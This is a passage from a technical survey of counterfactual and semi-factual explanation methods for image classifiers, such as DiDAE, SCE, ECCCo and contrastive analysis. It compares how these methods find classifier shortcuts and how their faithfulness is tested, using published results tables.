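The classifier with two features from the previous section had $w=(3,4)$, $b=0$ and a query at $(-0.6,-0.3)$ with a score of −3. With invented limits for three directions, the edits would be:

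| Direction $v$ | $w\cdot v$ | Step to the boundary | Step the data allow | Score after the edit | Result for the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | 1.00 | 0.8 | −0.6 | semi-factual |
| (0, 1) | 4 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.0 | counterfactual |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | none | 1.5 | −3.0 | semi-factual |

An edit that stops short of the boundary is a semi-factual, though Bender and colleagues do not discuss semi-factuals. It shows that the probe would give the query the same class even if the query had as much of one feature as any validation image. That is close to Aryal and Keane's idea of a good semi-factual. The limits also stop edits that run parallel to the boundary from growing indefinitely.

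The edited vector for these semi-factuals may still combine features in a way that no real image does, because the limits apply to the amount of one feature at a time. A single odd validation image can also set the limit. If the query already has the largest amount of a feature, the edit changes nothing.

An earlier version of the method in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* always moved by $2\delta^*$, twice the distance to the boundary. This makes every edit a counterfactual for the probe, but some edits are unreasonably large. If $w\cdot v$ were 0.01 in the example, the edit would be 600 units long.

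### Drawing the edited vector

During training, the diffusion model receives each image's feature vector along with the noisy image. For an image $x$, noise $\epsilon$ and a noisy version $x_t$, training minimises the average of

$$\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,F(x))-\epsilon\big\|^2$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise and $t$ indicates how much noise the image contains.

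Many images share roughly the same features, so starting from random noise would produce a different picture with the intended features instead of a changed version of the query. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022) solved this by representing an image with its CLIP vector and a noise pattern that holds everything else the decoder needs. DiDAE likewise finds noise from which the diffusion model redraws the query when given $z$, then runs the model on the same noise with $z'$.

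There are two ways to find that noise. DDIM inversion runs the denoising process backwards, but small errors add up and smooth away fine detail. Edit-friendly DDPM inversion adds separate random noise to the query at each of 20 to 50 noise levels, and records the correction the model needs to get from each noisy version to the next. Replaying these corrections with the original vector returns the query almost exactly.

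The noise can also contain too much information about the query. Bender and colleagues observe that, for their decoder of natural photographs, the noise alone may be almost enough to reconstruct the image, so editing the feature vector has little effect. They therefore double the vector's influence on each denoising step. Mirror-CFE's skip connections can cause the same problem.

DiDAE is fast because it calculates no gradients and runs no search for each image. On Square, it produced 47.8 counterfactuals per second, compared with 0.02 for SCE, its strongest gradient-based rival. On slides of human tissue, where DiDAE uses a larger decoder, its speed advantage shrank to a factor of 17.

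### Finding the directions a classifier uses

A dictionary of 6,144 atoms contains many that a given classifier ignores. Researchers usually interpret an atom by looking at the images that contain the most of it. For photographs of freight and passenger cars, this method yields an atom called "trains", which does little to explain how a classifier tells the two apart.

The images can also leave it unclear what an atom means. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, tested whether decoded edits help. They used sparse autoencoders on two encoders, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, and gave a language model different kinds of evidence about a feature. The model then had to predict which of two new photographs contained more of it, so guessing would be right half the time. These are its accuracies for DINOv3 features:

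| Evidence about the feature | Birds (NABirds) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with the most of it | 66.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| The same, plus decoded edits | 68.2% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| Images with the most and the least of it | 73.0% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| The same, plus decoded edits | 74.8% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

Edits improved the predictions slightly for birds and cars but worsened them for ImageNet. Real images with little of the feature helped much more than the edits did. The experiment had no human participants, and it concerned what a feature means, not whether a classifier uses it.

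To find out which atoms a classifier uses, Bender and colleagues first approximate the classifier with a weighted sum of the atoms' amounts. They use lasso regression, which penalises the size of the weights and so sets most of them to zero. The atoms that keep a weight become candidates, and DiDAE edits each of them in every image of a dataset. It then counts three things:

- A latent flip is an edit that crosses the boundary of the approximate linear classifier.
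- An ambient flip is a latent flip after which the real classifier also gives the decoded image a different class from the query.
- A verified flip is an ambient flip for which the encoder confirms that the decoded image has more or less of the intended atom, as requested.

The number of verified flips determines the ranking. The difference matters in a test where the researchers planted a shortcut. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched ImageNet for features that make a classifier predict a class even when the object is missing. They found 322 in 233 classes. One was the jet of water that fireboats spray, which can make a classifier mistake a fountain for a fireboat.

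A linear probe trained on all the photographs of fireboats and lifeboats was at least 99.6% accurate, which left almost nothing to repair. Bender and colleagues therefore kept only the training photographs of fireboats with the water-jet atom and of lifeboats without it. A new probe trained on these could use the jet as a shortcut. The jet ranked first among all the atoms, with 444 latent flips, 109 ambient flips and 92 verified flips. An atom called "hertfordshire" had the second most latent flips, 309, but only 4 verified ones. A ranking based on the vectors alone would have made it look almost as important as the jet.

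Most of the jet's losses occurred in decoding the vector into an image, where 335 of the 444 flips disappeared. It is unclear from the counts whether the approximation of the classifier was inaccurate or the decoder failed to render the change. The test was also easier than a real search, because the researchers had planted the shortcut using an atom from the same dictionary. The test shows that the ranking can find a shortcut that is in the dictionary, but not that a dictionary will contain an ordinary classifier's shortcuts.

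A verified flip is also weaker evidence than its name suggests, because although the amount of the atom has to move in the right direction, it may move only slightly, and everything else in the picture may change too. Verification removes some false alarms but cannot recover atoms the method missed. If the approximation gives an atom no weight, DiDAE never generates an edit of it, even if the real classifier depends on it.

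### Retraining on the counterfactuals

Once researchers know about a shortcut, they can use its counterfactuals to repair the classifier. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced a method for this. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people around him.) Counterfactual knowledge distillation works as follows:

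1. An explanation method generates counterfactuals for the training images.
2. A teacher decides whether each one changes the feature that defines the class or only something irrelevant.
3. If the change is irrelevant, the image joins the training data with the label of the original.
4. The classifier trains further on the enlarged dataset.

Suppose a classifier has learned to associate blond hair with women. Its counterfactual for a blond woman may be a blond man, whom it classifies as not blond. The teacher labels the hair as still blond, so the procedure adds the picture to the training data as an example of blond hair. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that such false counterfactuals tend to fall into groups that the data lack, like blond men. True counterfactuals tend to fall into groups that are already large,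 so adding them would increase the imbalance. DiDAE's version of the procedure discards them.

The teacher can be a person or an oracle (a classifier trained without the shortcut). In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) also use the teacher to choose the best version of the repaired classifier. They measure how many of the classifier's new counterfactuals the teacher accepts as true, because ordinary validation data may contain the same shortcut as the training data.

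DiDAE can reduce the teacher's work because every counterfactual comes with the direction that produced it. With 10 directions, 5 classifiers and 100 counterfactuals per direction, a teacher would make 5,000 decisions to judge every picture, but only 10 to judge each direction once from a collage of examples. On Square, judging directions worked as well as an oracle that judged every picture, but on portraits it was about a third less effective because the directions were less cleanly separated.

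### How much the repair helps

Bender and colleagues measure the repair by Gain, the percentage of the remaining error that it removes:

$$\text{Gain}=100\times\frac{A_{\text{after}}-A_{\text{before}}}{1-A_{\text{before}}}$$

$A$ is the average group accuracy. The test images are divided into groups by class and shortcut, such as blond men, blond women, other men and other women, and each group's accuracy counts equally in the average. A rise in $A$ from 80% to 90% is a Gain of 50, and a negative Gain means that the classifier got worse.

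The experiments compared DiDAE with five other methods on three tasks, each with a shortcut in the training data. On Square, the brightness of the background almost always matched that of the square. On CelebA, being male almost always went with not being blond. On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images, the hospital an image came from always matched whether it showed a tumour. The classifiers were ordinary ResNets trained from scratch, not linear probes, and the teacher was an oracle.

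| Method | Square | CelebA | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAE | 0.0 | 5.0 | 12.5 |
| DiME | 69.1 | 16.0 | −3.9 |
| ACE | 38.8 | 7.1 | 7.4 |
| FastDiME | 66.3 | 13.1 | 15.3 |
| SCE | 90.6 | 23.4 | 22.2 |
| DiDAE | 77.0 | 35.5 | 35.0 |

DAE moves feature vectors straight across the boundary, like Mirror-CFE, while the next four methods guide a diffusion model with the classifier's gradients. SCE, from *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025), clearly performed best on Square. It restricts its edits to separate regions of the image, which suits a task where the square and the background occupy different places. DiDAE performed best on the other two tasks, although SCE, DiME and ACE had only one run each there. DiDAE's results on Camelyon17 had a standard deviation of 10 points across runs.

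DiDAE also had an advantage over its rivals on CelebA. Its dictionary there had just two directions, fitted to the labels for blond hair (the class) and for being male (the shortcut), so it did not have to detect that the classifier used a person's sex. Changing the sex of people in the training photographs while keeping their hair labels might have helped regardless of what the classifier had learned. The Camelyon17 result is better evidence in this respect, because the dictionary came from a sparse autoencoder trained without labels.

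The choice of inversion affects Gain about as much as the choice of method does. In a single run on CelebA, Gain was 32.7 with edit-friendly inversion and 21.3 with DDIM inversion, which is slightly below SCE's 23.4. On Square, DDIM inversion scored higher, at 88.6 compared with 79.2 for edit-friendly inversion. A higher Gain may therefore reflect how well a method draws its counterfactuals for a particular dataset rather than how well it explains the classifier.

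Gain was higher when the classifier was a linear probe on the encoder that DiDAE edits. It reached 84.7 on Square and 70.6 on CelebA, compared with 79.2 and 32.7 for the ResNets in the same run. Deleting the shortcut's direction from every feature vector and retraining the probe instead achieved only 53.4 and 22.6. Bender and colleagues suggest that encoders store the same information in several directions, so deleting one leaves the others, while a picture of a blond man changes all of them at once.

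### Rail tracks and freight cars

The ranking's most interesting result comes from an unmodified probe that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars using DINOv3 features. An atom named "bin" came first, and its counterfactuals changed the body of the car, which is a legitimate reason for the classification. Rail tracks came next, with 40 verified flips, followed by graffiti. Neuhaus and colleagues had already reported graffiti as a shortcut for freight cars, but the tracks were a new finding.

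The counterfactuals also showed that the atom's name, "Tracks", is too broad. The atom represents a central view along a track that recedes into the distance, rather than rails anywhere in the picture. The edited pictures often contain no train, yet the probe classifies the empty track as a freight car.

Bender and colleagues repaired this probe and three other classifiers with counterfactuals for the directions that the teacher had marked as shortcuts:

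| Task | Shortcut | Average group accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the number 128 among other numbers | the number 713 | 74% → 87% | 48.7 |
| Crocodile or lizard | surroundings | 57% → 64% | 16.3 |
| Freight or passenger car | rail tracks | 96.4% → 97.2% | 21.6 |
| Fireboat or lifeboat | water jet (planted) and two others | 95.5% → 98.1% | 58.4 |

For the boats, accuracy improved most where it should have, on photographs without a water jet, rising from 93.4% to 98.1%. On photographs with one, it rose only from 98.8% to 99.3%.

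The improvement for the railway cars is much less certain. Before the repair, the probe misclassified only 1 of 28 freight cars with tracks and 1 of 17 passenger cars with tracks. Since each of the four groups counts for a quarter of the average, correcting the freight car would add 0.9 percentage points, and correcting the passenger car would add 1.5. The improvement was 0.8 points, so it could depend on a single photograph, which makes the repair weaker evidence of the shortcut than the counterfactuals are.

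### Approximate classifiers and redrawn scenes

DiDAE needs no approximation if the classifier is a linear probe on the same encoder as the dictionary. An edit to the features that flips the predicted class then changes the classifier's actual decision, and the picture only illustrates that change. For a ResNet, the linear classifier in feature space is an approximation, so a flip there is only a prediction of how the ResNet will classify the edited image.

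The railway probe is also linear, but it takes DINOv3 features as input, while the dictionary and decoder use CLIP features, so the probe cannot classify an edited CLIP vector directly. DiDAE has to approximate the probe using CLIP features, decode the edited vector into an image and encode that image with DINOv3. The result then depends on the decoder too, and a poorly decoded image can produce a misleading explanation. The edits also cannot target anything that DINOv3 represents and CLIP does not, even if the probe relies on it.

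A larger dictionary would not necessarily help. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) made pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain or a striped belly, and checked whether the atoms matched to that attribute responded. Larger dictionaries matched human labels better but tended to respond less reliably to such changes, and medium-sized ones offered the best compromise. A sparse autoencoder can split a concept, with one atom for stripes and another for bellies, and editing a single atom then changes only part of what a person would call one feature. Bender and colleagues edited two atoms at once for the crocodiles and lizards, because a single atom often could not change the class within its limits. One such edit replaced the rocks behind a lizard with grass.

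The biggest problem with the ImageNet counterfactuals is that many change far more than the intended feature. An edit for "tracks" often redraws the whole scene instead of just adding rails to a photograph of a passenger car. Bender and colleagues suspect this happens because photographs of trains vary much more than portraits, so the decoder may have to jump from one kind of scene to another, but they have not tested this. If the car disappears when the tracks appear, the classifier's prediction may have changed because of the tracks, the missing car or the different viewpoint. Adding tracks to the original photograph without changing the car would separate these possibilities.

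## How faithfulness is measured, and what the measurements show

A generator is more misleading when its pictures look right than when they are visibly wrong. If an edit for rail tracks removes the whole train, viewers can see the mistake. Altmeyer and colleagues object that when the pictures look right, viewers may attribute to the classifier what only the generator has learned, as with the 7 that REVISE drew. Checking validity does not reveal this error, because a counterfactual is valid if the classifier assigns it the intended class, however it was produced. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) describes the same ambiguity in medical scans, where a change may come from the classifier's decision boundary, the generator's assumptions about images, or artifacts of the search.

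### Sampling what a classifier has learned

Altmeyer and colleagues' definitions of plausibility and faithfulness differ only in the distribution they refer to. Plausibility refers to $p(x\mid y')$, the true distribution of class $y'$, while faithfulness refers to $p_\theta(x\mid y')$, the distribution that a classifier with weights $\theta$ has learned for that class.

A classifier does not normally output such a distribution, so they derive one from its scores. The energy $E(x)$ of an image is minus its score for class $y'$ before softmax, and images with low energy count as likely. To draw samples, they start from random noise and repeat the following step 500 times, where $r_j$ is fresh random noise:

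$$x_{j+1}=x_j-\frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\nabla E(x_j)+\epsilon\,r_j$$

The gradient term raises the score for the class, and the noise keeps the samples from all ending up at the same image. A counterfactual's unfaithfulness is its average distance from these samples, and its implausibility is its average distance from real images of the class.

However, an ordinary classifier's probabilities don't fully determine this distribution. Adding the same vector $v$ to every row of the weight matrix $W$ changes all class scores by $v\cdot z$. Softmax cancels the change, so the classifier gives every image the same probabilities as before, but the energies change, and so do the samples. The same counterfactual can therefore get different unfaithfulness scores under two classifiers that assign the same probabilities to every image.

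The samples may also be atypical of the distribution. The experiments used a step size of 2 (the $\epsilon^2$ in the formula) and noise of 0.01, which is about 140 times weaker than the formula requires. Setting step size and noise separately is common practice, but with so little noise the procedure mostly moves towards images with extreme scores.

### A search without a generator

Altmeyer and colleagues' own method, ECCCo (energy-constrained conformal counterfactuals), searches the pixels directly and minimises

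$$\ell(f(x'),y')+\lambda_1\,d(x,x')+\lambda_2\,E(x')+\lambda_3\,\Omega(x')$$

The first two terms come from Wachter and colleagues. The energy term pulls the image towards what the classifier has learned about the class, and $\Omega$ penalises ambiguous images.

ECCCo measures ambiguity with conformal prediction. This technique uses images held back from training to find a probability threshold that the correct label reaches for, say, 95% of them. For a new image, it lists every label that reaches the threshold. A clear 7 might get only the label 7, while an unclear one might get 1, 7 and 9. $\Omega$ is a smooth version of the length of this list. A variant called ECCCo+ runs the same search over principal components, the directions in which the data vary most, using as many of them as REVISE's VAE has latent features.

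The table shows unfaithfulness, then implausibility, for two of the datasets, California house prices and handwritten digits. Lower is better for both measures. The joint energy models are networks trained to generate data as well as classify it.

| Classifier | Search of Wachter and colleagues | REVISE | ECCCo | ECCCo+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houses, five ordinary networks | 4.04, 1.13 | 3.96, 0.58 | 3.69, 1.94 | 3.88, 1.20 |
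| Houses, five joint energy models | 1.71, 0.99 | 1.39, 0.59 | 1.40, 0.69 | 1.28, 0.60 |
| Digits, simple network | 0.247, 0.344 | 0.248, 0.301 | 0.243, 0.420 | 0.246, 0.306 |
| Digits, convolutional network | 0.249, 0.335 | 0.248, 0.301 | 0.248, 0.387 | 0.248, 0.310 |

The results for houses fit the objection well. With ordinary networks, REVISE's counterfactuals were by far the most plausible but only slightly more faithful than those from the plain search. ECCCo's were the most faithful and the least plausible. With joint energy models, ECCCo+'s counterfactuals were the most faithful and almost as plausible as REVISE's. A realistic counterfactual from ECCCo+ is therefore some evidence that the classifier itself has learned what realistic data look like.

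The claim that a generator makes explanations less faithful has good support from the housing data but hardly any from the digit images. Unfaithfulness on the digits ranges only from 0.243 to 0.249, and for the convolutional network REVISE ties with ECCCo to three decimal places. Some of the differences are larger than chance would explain, but they are tiny, possibly because the samples look so unlike digits that every digit is about equally far from them. The argument for the claim doesn't depend on these scores, however.

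The appendix describes a version of ECCCo that Altmeyer and colleagues tried and discarded. It minimises unfaithfulness directly, and its unfaithfulness score on digits was 0.10. With the energy and unfaithfulness terms switched off, this version and ECCCo should run the same search. For a single joint energy model on the housing data, both then had an implausibility of 1.07 and a distance of 1.12 from the query, but their unfaithfulness scores were 1.00 and 2.13. Apparently identical counterfactuals got very different scores, so the 0.10 is probably not comparable with the other results.

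In *Counterfactual Training* (2026), Altmeyer, Buszydlik and van Deursen change the classifier instead of the search for counterfactuals. They use counterfactuals during training so that the classifier's explanations are plausible. This also makes it more robust to adversarial attacks. The method may produce a better classifier, but it does not explain one already in use.

### Why researchers keep the generator

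Goldwasser and Hooker defend generators by arguing that a gradient search over pixels tends to return adversarial examples. They add that even without this problem, blind changes to 200,000 pixel values are unlikely to mean anything to a viewer. Penalising the number of changed pixels doesn't help, because it rules out simple changes that affect the whole image, such as different lighting.

ECCCo is a partial counterexample, because in one published case it turned a 3 into a plausible 5 for the convolutional network without using a generator. But its image experiments cover only small greyscale pictures of digits and clothes, where a pixel search can go wrong in far fewer ways than in a colour photograph.

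*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, by Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, keeps the generator but argues that realism is not enough. Their method, SCE (smooth counterfactual explorer), follows three criteria that Swartout and Moore proposed in 1993 for expert systems:

- **Fidelity:** the change is realistic, and the classifier responds to it strongly, not just because of a local irregularity in its scores.
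- **Understandability:** only a few meaningful features change.
- **Sufficiency:** the user gets several different counterfactuals, because a decision may depend on more than one feature.

By these criteria, an ugly image that shows a classifier's reliance on the background is better than a beautiful one that hides it. A larger change can also be better than the smallest one. If a face is close to the boundary between smiling and serious, a faint pattern across many pixels may be enough to change the class, but a clear change to the mouth is easier to understand.

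SCE works as follows:

1. It trains a surrogate, a second network that imitates the classifier. The training data include attacked images and blends of two images, and the surrogate's activation functions are smooth, so its scores change gradually.
2. It adds noise to the query, removes it with a diffusion model, and passes the surrogate's gradient back through that process to find the next change.
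3. After each step, it restores the original pixels in some regions and blocks changes that resemble earlier counterfactuals.
4. It stops when the original classifier changes its answer.

### Does the change of class transfer?

To detect adversarial counterfactuals, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues train another imitation of the classifier from different starting weights. The non-adversarial rate is the share of successful counterfactuals that also change the class in this test network:

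$$\text{NA}=\frac{\text{counterfactuals that change the class in both networks}}{\text{counterfactuals that change the class in the original}}$$

An image that exploits a weakness specific to one set of weights should fail this test. But the rate excludes failed attempts, so a method can score 100% with very few successes. To correct for this, the table multiplies the rate by the share of attempts that succeed, for three tasks with a planted shortcut. In the smile task, the shortcut is a copyright mark in the corner that usually appears on pictures of smiling people.

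| Method | Square | Smile with copyright mark | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 3.4% × 100% = 3.4% | 34.0% × 55.9% = 19.0% | 56.5% × 29.2% = 16.5% |
| DiME | 31.9% × 28.4% = 9.1% | 88.5% × 12.4% = 11.0% | 93.0% × 44.6% = 41.5% |
| FastDiME | 24.0% × 36.7% = 8.8% | 57.5% × 14.8% = 8.5% | 77.5% × 60.0% = 46.5% |
| SCE | 100% × 96.1% = 96.1% | 94.0% × 100% = 94.0% | 53.0% × 100% = 53.0% |

Validity can be misleading. For smiles, DiME changed the class in 88.5% of attempts, but seven out of eight of those changes did not transfer. SCE ranks first on all three tasks, although its lead on the Camelyon17 tissue images shrinks from 40 percentage points to 6.5 when failures are included.

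SCE may also benefit from the test's design, because the test network is an imitation of the classifier, like the surrogate that SCE searches. If Bender, Herrmann and colleagues trained both in the same way, SCE's counterfactuals have an advantage over those of the other methods.

They also removed parts of SCE one at a time and repeated the test on Square:

| Version | Class changed | Non-adversarial rate | Gain |
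|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 96.1% | 93.4 |
| Without the diffusion model | 48.5% | 41.4% | 32.8 |
| Without the smoothed surrogate | 2.0% | 50.0% | 0.0 |
| Without restoring pixels | 100% | 93.6% | 68.7 |
| Without blocking similar changes | 98.0% | 89.0% | 89.9 |

The results without the diffusion model support Goldwasser and Hooker's argument. More than half of the successful counterfactuals failed to transfer, even with a smoothed surrogate and images that show only a square on a plain background.

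Without the surrogate, the search has to follow the original classifier's gradient and almost never succeeds. The problem resembles the flat stretches Theobald and colleagues found between digits. This version's non-adversarial rate of 50% means little because it is based on only 2% of the attempts.

A counterfactual can transfer to an imitation of the classifier and still be meaningless to people, because the imitation may well learn the same predictive but incomprehensible patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described. In their later work on DiDAE, Bender and colleagues call criteria of this kind "necessary but not sufficient". In their experiment on blond hair, 95.4% of the counterfactuals from DAE transferred, but retraining on them removed only 5% of the classifier's remaining error.

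The test can also reject accurate information, because a blind spot that exists only in the classifier's weights still affects its answers. For example, one of SCE's counterfactuals for a smiling face leaves the smile unchanged and adds a dark outline around the face. This fits the usual description of an adversarial example, because people would still call the face smiling, but anyone planning to use the classifier would want to know that an outline can change its answer.

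### When the surrogate replaces the classifier

In SCE, the surrogate determines the direction of each change, and the original classifier only determines when to stop. The surrogate was trained on attacked images, so it probably responds less to brittle patterns than the original does. The counterfactual then shows a visible change that is enough to alter the original's answer, but the original may rely mainly on a pattern the surrogate has learned to ignore. Altmeyer and colleagues' objection to generators therefore applies to surrogates too.

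Checking that the two networks agree on real photographs doesn't solve this, because they can agree on every photograph and still respond differently to an edited one. They can also give the same answer for different reasons. ABELE's decision tree and DiDAE's linear approximation have the same limitation.

The best evidence for SCE is that its counterfactuals help repair the original classifier. On the smile task with the copyright mark, Gain was 69.6 for SCE, 37.8 for ACE, 8.3 for FastDiME and 3.0 for DiME. Because the surrogate's counterfactuals helped remove the shortcut from the original classifier, the surrogate is very unlikely to have lost that shortcut itself. For a vision transformer trained on the same task, SCE's Gain was only 30.9, but still the highest.

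Square also allows a more direct check, because the researchers know that the classifier relies on background brightness. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues divide how often the counterfactuals change this feature by how often they should. DiME scored 0%, although it changed the class in almost a third of attempts, while SCE scored 103.9%. A score above 100% means that the background changed more often than it should have, so a higher score is not always better.

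Scores can change a lot from one benchmark to another. In Bender and colleagues' later comparison on Square, Gain rose from 9.3 to 69.1 for DiME and from −3.3 to 66.3 for FastDiME, while SCE's fell slightly, from 93.4 to 90.6. The training and repair procedures may have differed between the two papers. SCE scored highest both times, but the size of its lead depends on the set-up.

### Counterfactuals that never consult the classifier

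*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) generates counterfactuals without a classifier. It compares two sets of images, such as brain scans with and without tumours. An encoder for StyleGAN2 turns each image into a latent vector, and a second network splits this vector into a common part $c$ and a salient part $s$ that add up to the original vector.

Two other networks help keep the parts separate during training. One predicts from $c$ which set the scan belongs to, and the other predicts $s$ from $c$. The splitting network learns to make both predictions fail. To add a tumour to a healthy scan, the method combines the healthy scan's common part with the salient part of a scan that has a tumour, and generates an image from the two. A final step restores fine detail.

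He and Gori tested the results on a classifier trained on real scans, and compared them with methods that follow the classifier's gradient:

| Method | Uses the classifier | Class changed by adding a tumour | Class changed by removing a tumour | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | yes | 97.7% | 89.5% | 21.4 |
| DiME | yes | 94.7% | 74.1% | 294 |
| FastDiME | yes | 90.5% | 69.6% | 16.1 |
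| Contrastive analysis | no | 95.3% | 91.4% | 0.25 |

A method that uses no information about the classifier can therefore change the classifier's answer about as often as the best method that uses its gradients. High validity is not evidence that a method's explanations reveal anything about the classifier.

He and Gori consider it an advantage that their method doesn't depend on the classifier, because methods that use a classifier's gradients can reproduce its biases, such as a reliance on shortcuts. This is a good reason to use their method to generate realistic scans, but people who want to explain a classifier are often trying to find those biases.

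Suppose that most patients with tumours went to a hospital whose scanner produces higher-contrast images. One classifier has learned to recognise tumours, and another uses only contrast. Contrastive analysis gives the same counterfactual for both. If that counterfactual adds a tumour and raises the contrast, both classifiers may change their answers. The counterfactual then shows how scans with and without tumours differ, but not which of those differences each classifier relies on.

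Comparing counterfactuals for different classifiers would reveal the problem. When Joshi and colleagues compared them for two hair-colour classifiers, apparent sex changed much more often for the biased classifier. With contrastive analysis, apparent sex would change equally often for both by construction.

### What each test can show

Papers on newer methods still mostly measure realism, closeness to the query and validity. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a fast diffusion method and evaluates it this way on four tasks with faces and one with chest X-rays. In the X-ray task, removing pacemakers, four of the six methods changed the class in 100% of cases, so validity barely distinguishes the methods. The paper does not test whether the changes transfer to another network.

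Methods that change an image very little can also score better on realism, since an unaltered photograph is perfectly realistic. When FiRe stopped as soon as the target class reached a probability of 85%, its FID for smiles improved from 3.47 to 1.98, but its score for how strongly it shifted the classifier's output fell from 0.66 to 0.62.

The following table compares the tests of faithfulness and shows which of them researchers have applied to semi-factuals of images:

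| Test | What a good result shows | What it cannot show | Applied to image semi-factuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | The real classifier gives the image the intended class | That the change is meaningful, or that the method used the classifier | Yes, to the pertinent positives of Luss and colleagues |
| Validity after blurring | The class does not depend only on fine noise | That the remaining change is meaningful, or that the blur had no effect of its own | No known case |
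| Transfer to another network | The effect does not depend on one set of weights | That people can interpret the change, or that the original relies on it most | No known case |
| Re-encoding the image | The image has the intended features, or at least more or less of one | That nothing else changed | As a training loss in Mirror-CFE |
| Surrogate fidelity | The surrogate predicts the classifier's answers on the tested images | That it does so for the same reasons, or on other images | Yes, in ABELE, whose neighbours include images in the query's class |
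| Recovery of a planted shortcut | The method can reveal a flaw that researchers know about | That it would find an unknown flaw | No known case |
| Gain after retraining | The images help to correct the classifier | That they show what it relied on, since extra varied images may help anyway | No known case |

Bender and colleagues give Gain the most weight because they measure it on real images that they did not use to generate the counterfactuals. They look next at randomly chosen examples, and only then at scores such as the non-adversarial rate.

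Tests of semi-factuals have mostly measured properties other than faithfulness. Kenny and Keane scored PIECE's semi-factuals by pixel distance and plausibility, neither of which shows whether the changed features matter to the classifier. Aryal and Keane restricted their benchmark to tabular data. They expect the same measures to work for images if researchers apply them to latent features, and they regard the lack of user studies as a severe limitation.

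*Relevant Irrelevance* (2024) uses a GAN to generate alterfactuals, a related kind of example, for image classifiers. An alterfactual changes the features that are irrelevant to the decision as much as possible, which corresponds to moving parallel to the decision boundary. In a picture of a face, for instance, the background and clothes might change completely while a smile classifier gives the same answer with the same confidence. Like the semi-factuals of PIECE and Mirror-CFE, alterfactuals keep the query's class, but they do not move closer to another class.

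Most of the tests in the table need some adjustment before they are useful for semi-factuals. A method that returns the query unaltered passes the validity test, and would normally pass the blurring, transfer and re-encoding tests too. The scores are informative only alongside a measure of how much the image has changed, excluding reconstruction error.

A stricter test would be to deliberately train one classifier to use a person's sex as a shortcut for recognising blond hair, and another to use only the hair. A semi-factual should be able to change the person's apparent sex substantially without losing the class for the second classifier, but not for the first. A method that produced the same semi-factuals for both would fail the test.

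Retraining could also work with semi-factuals whose true class has changed. If a method turns blond hair black and the classifier still predicts blond, a teacher can add the image to the training data with the correct label. The counterfactual procedure would miss this error because it uses only images that change the classifier's prediction.
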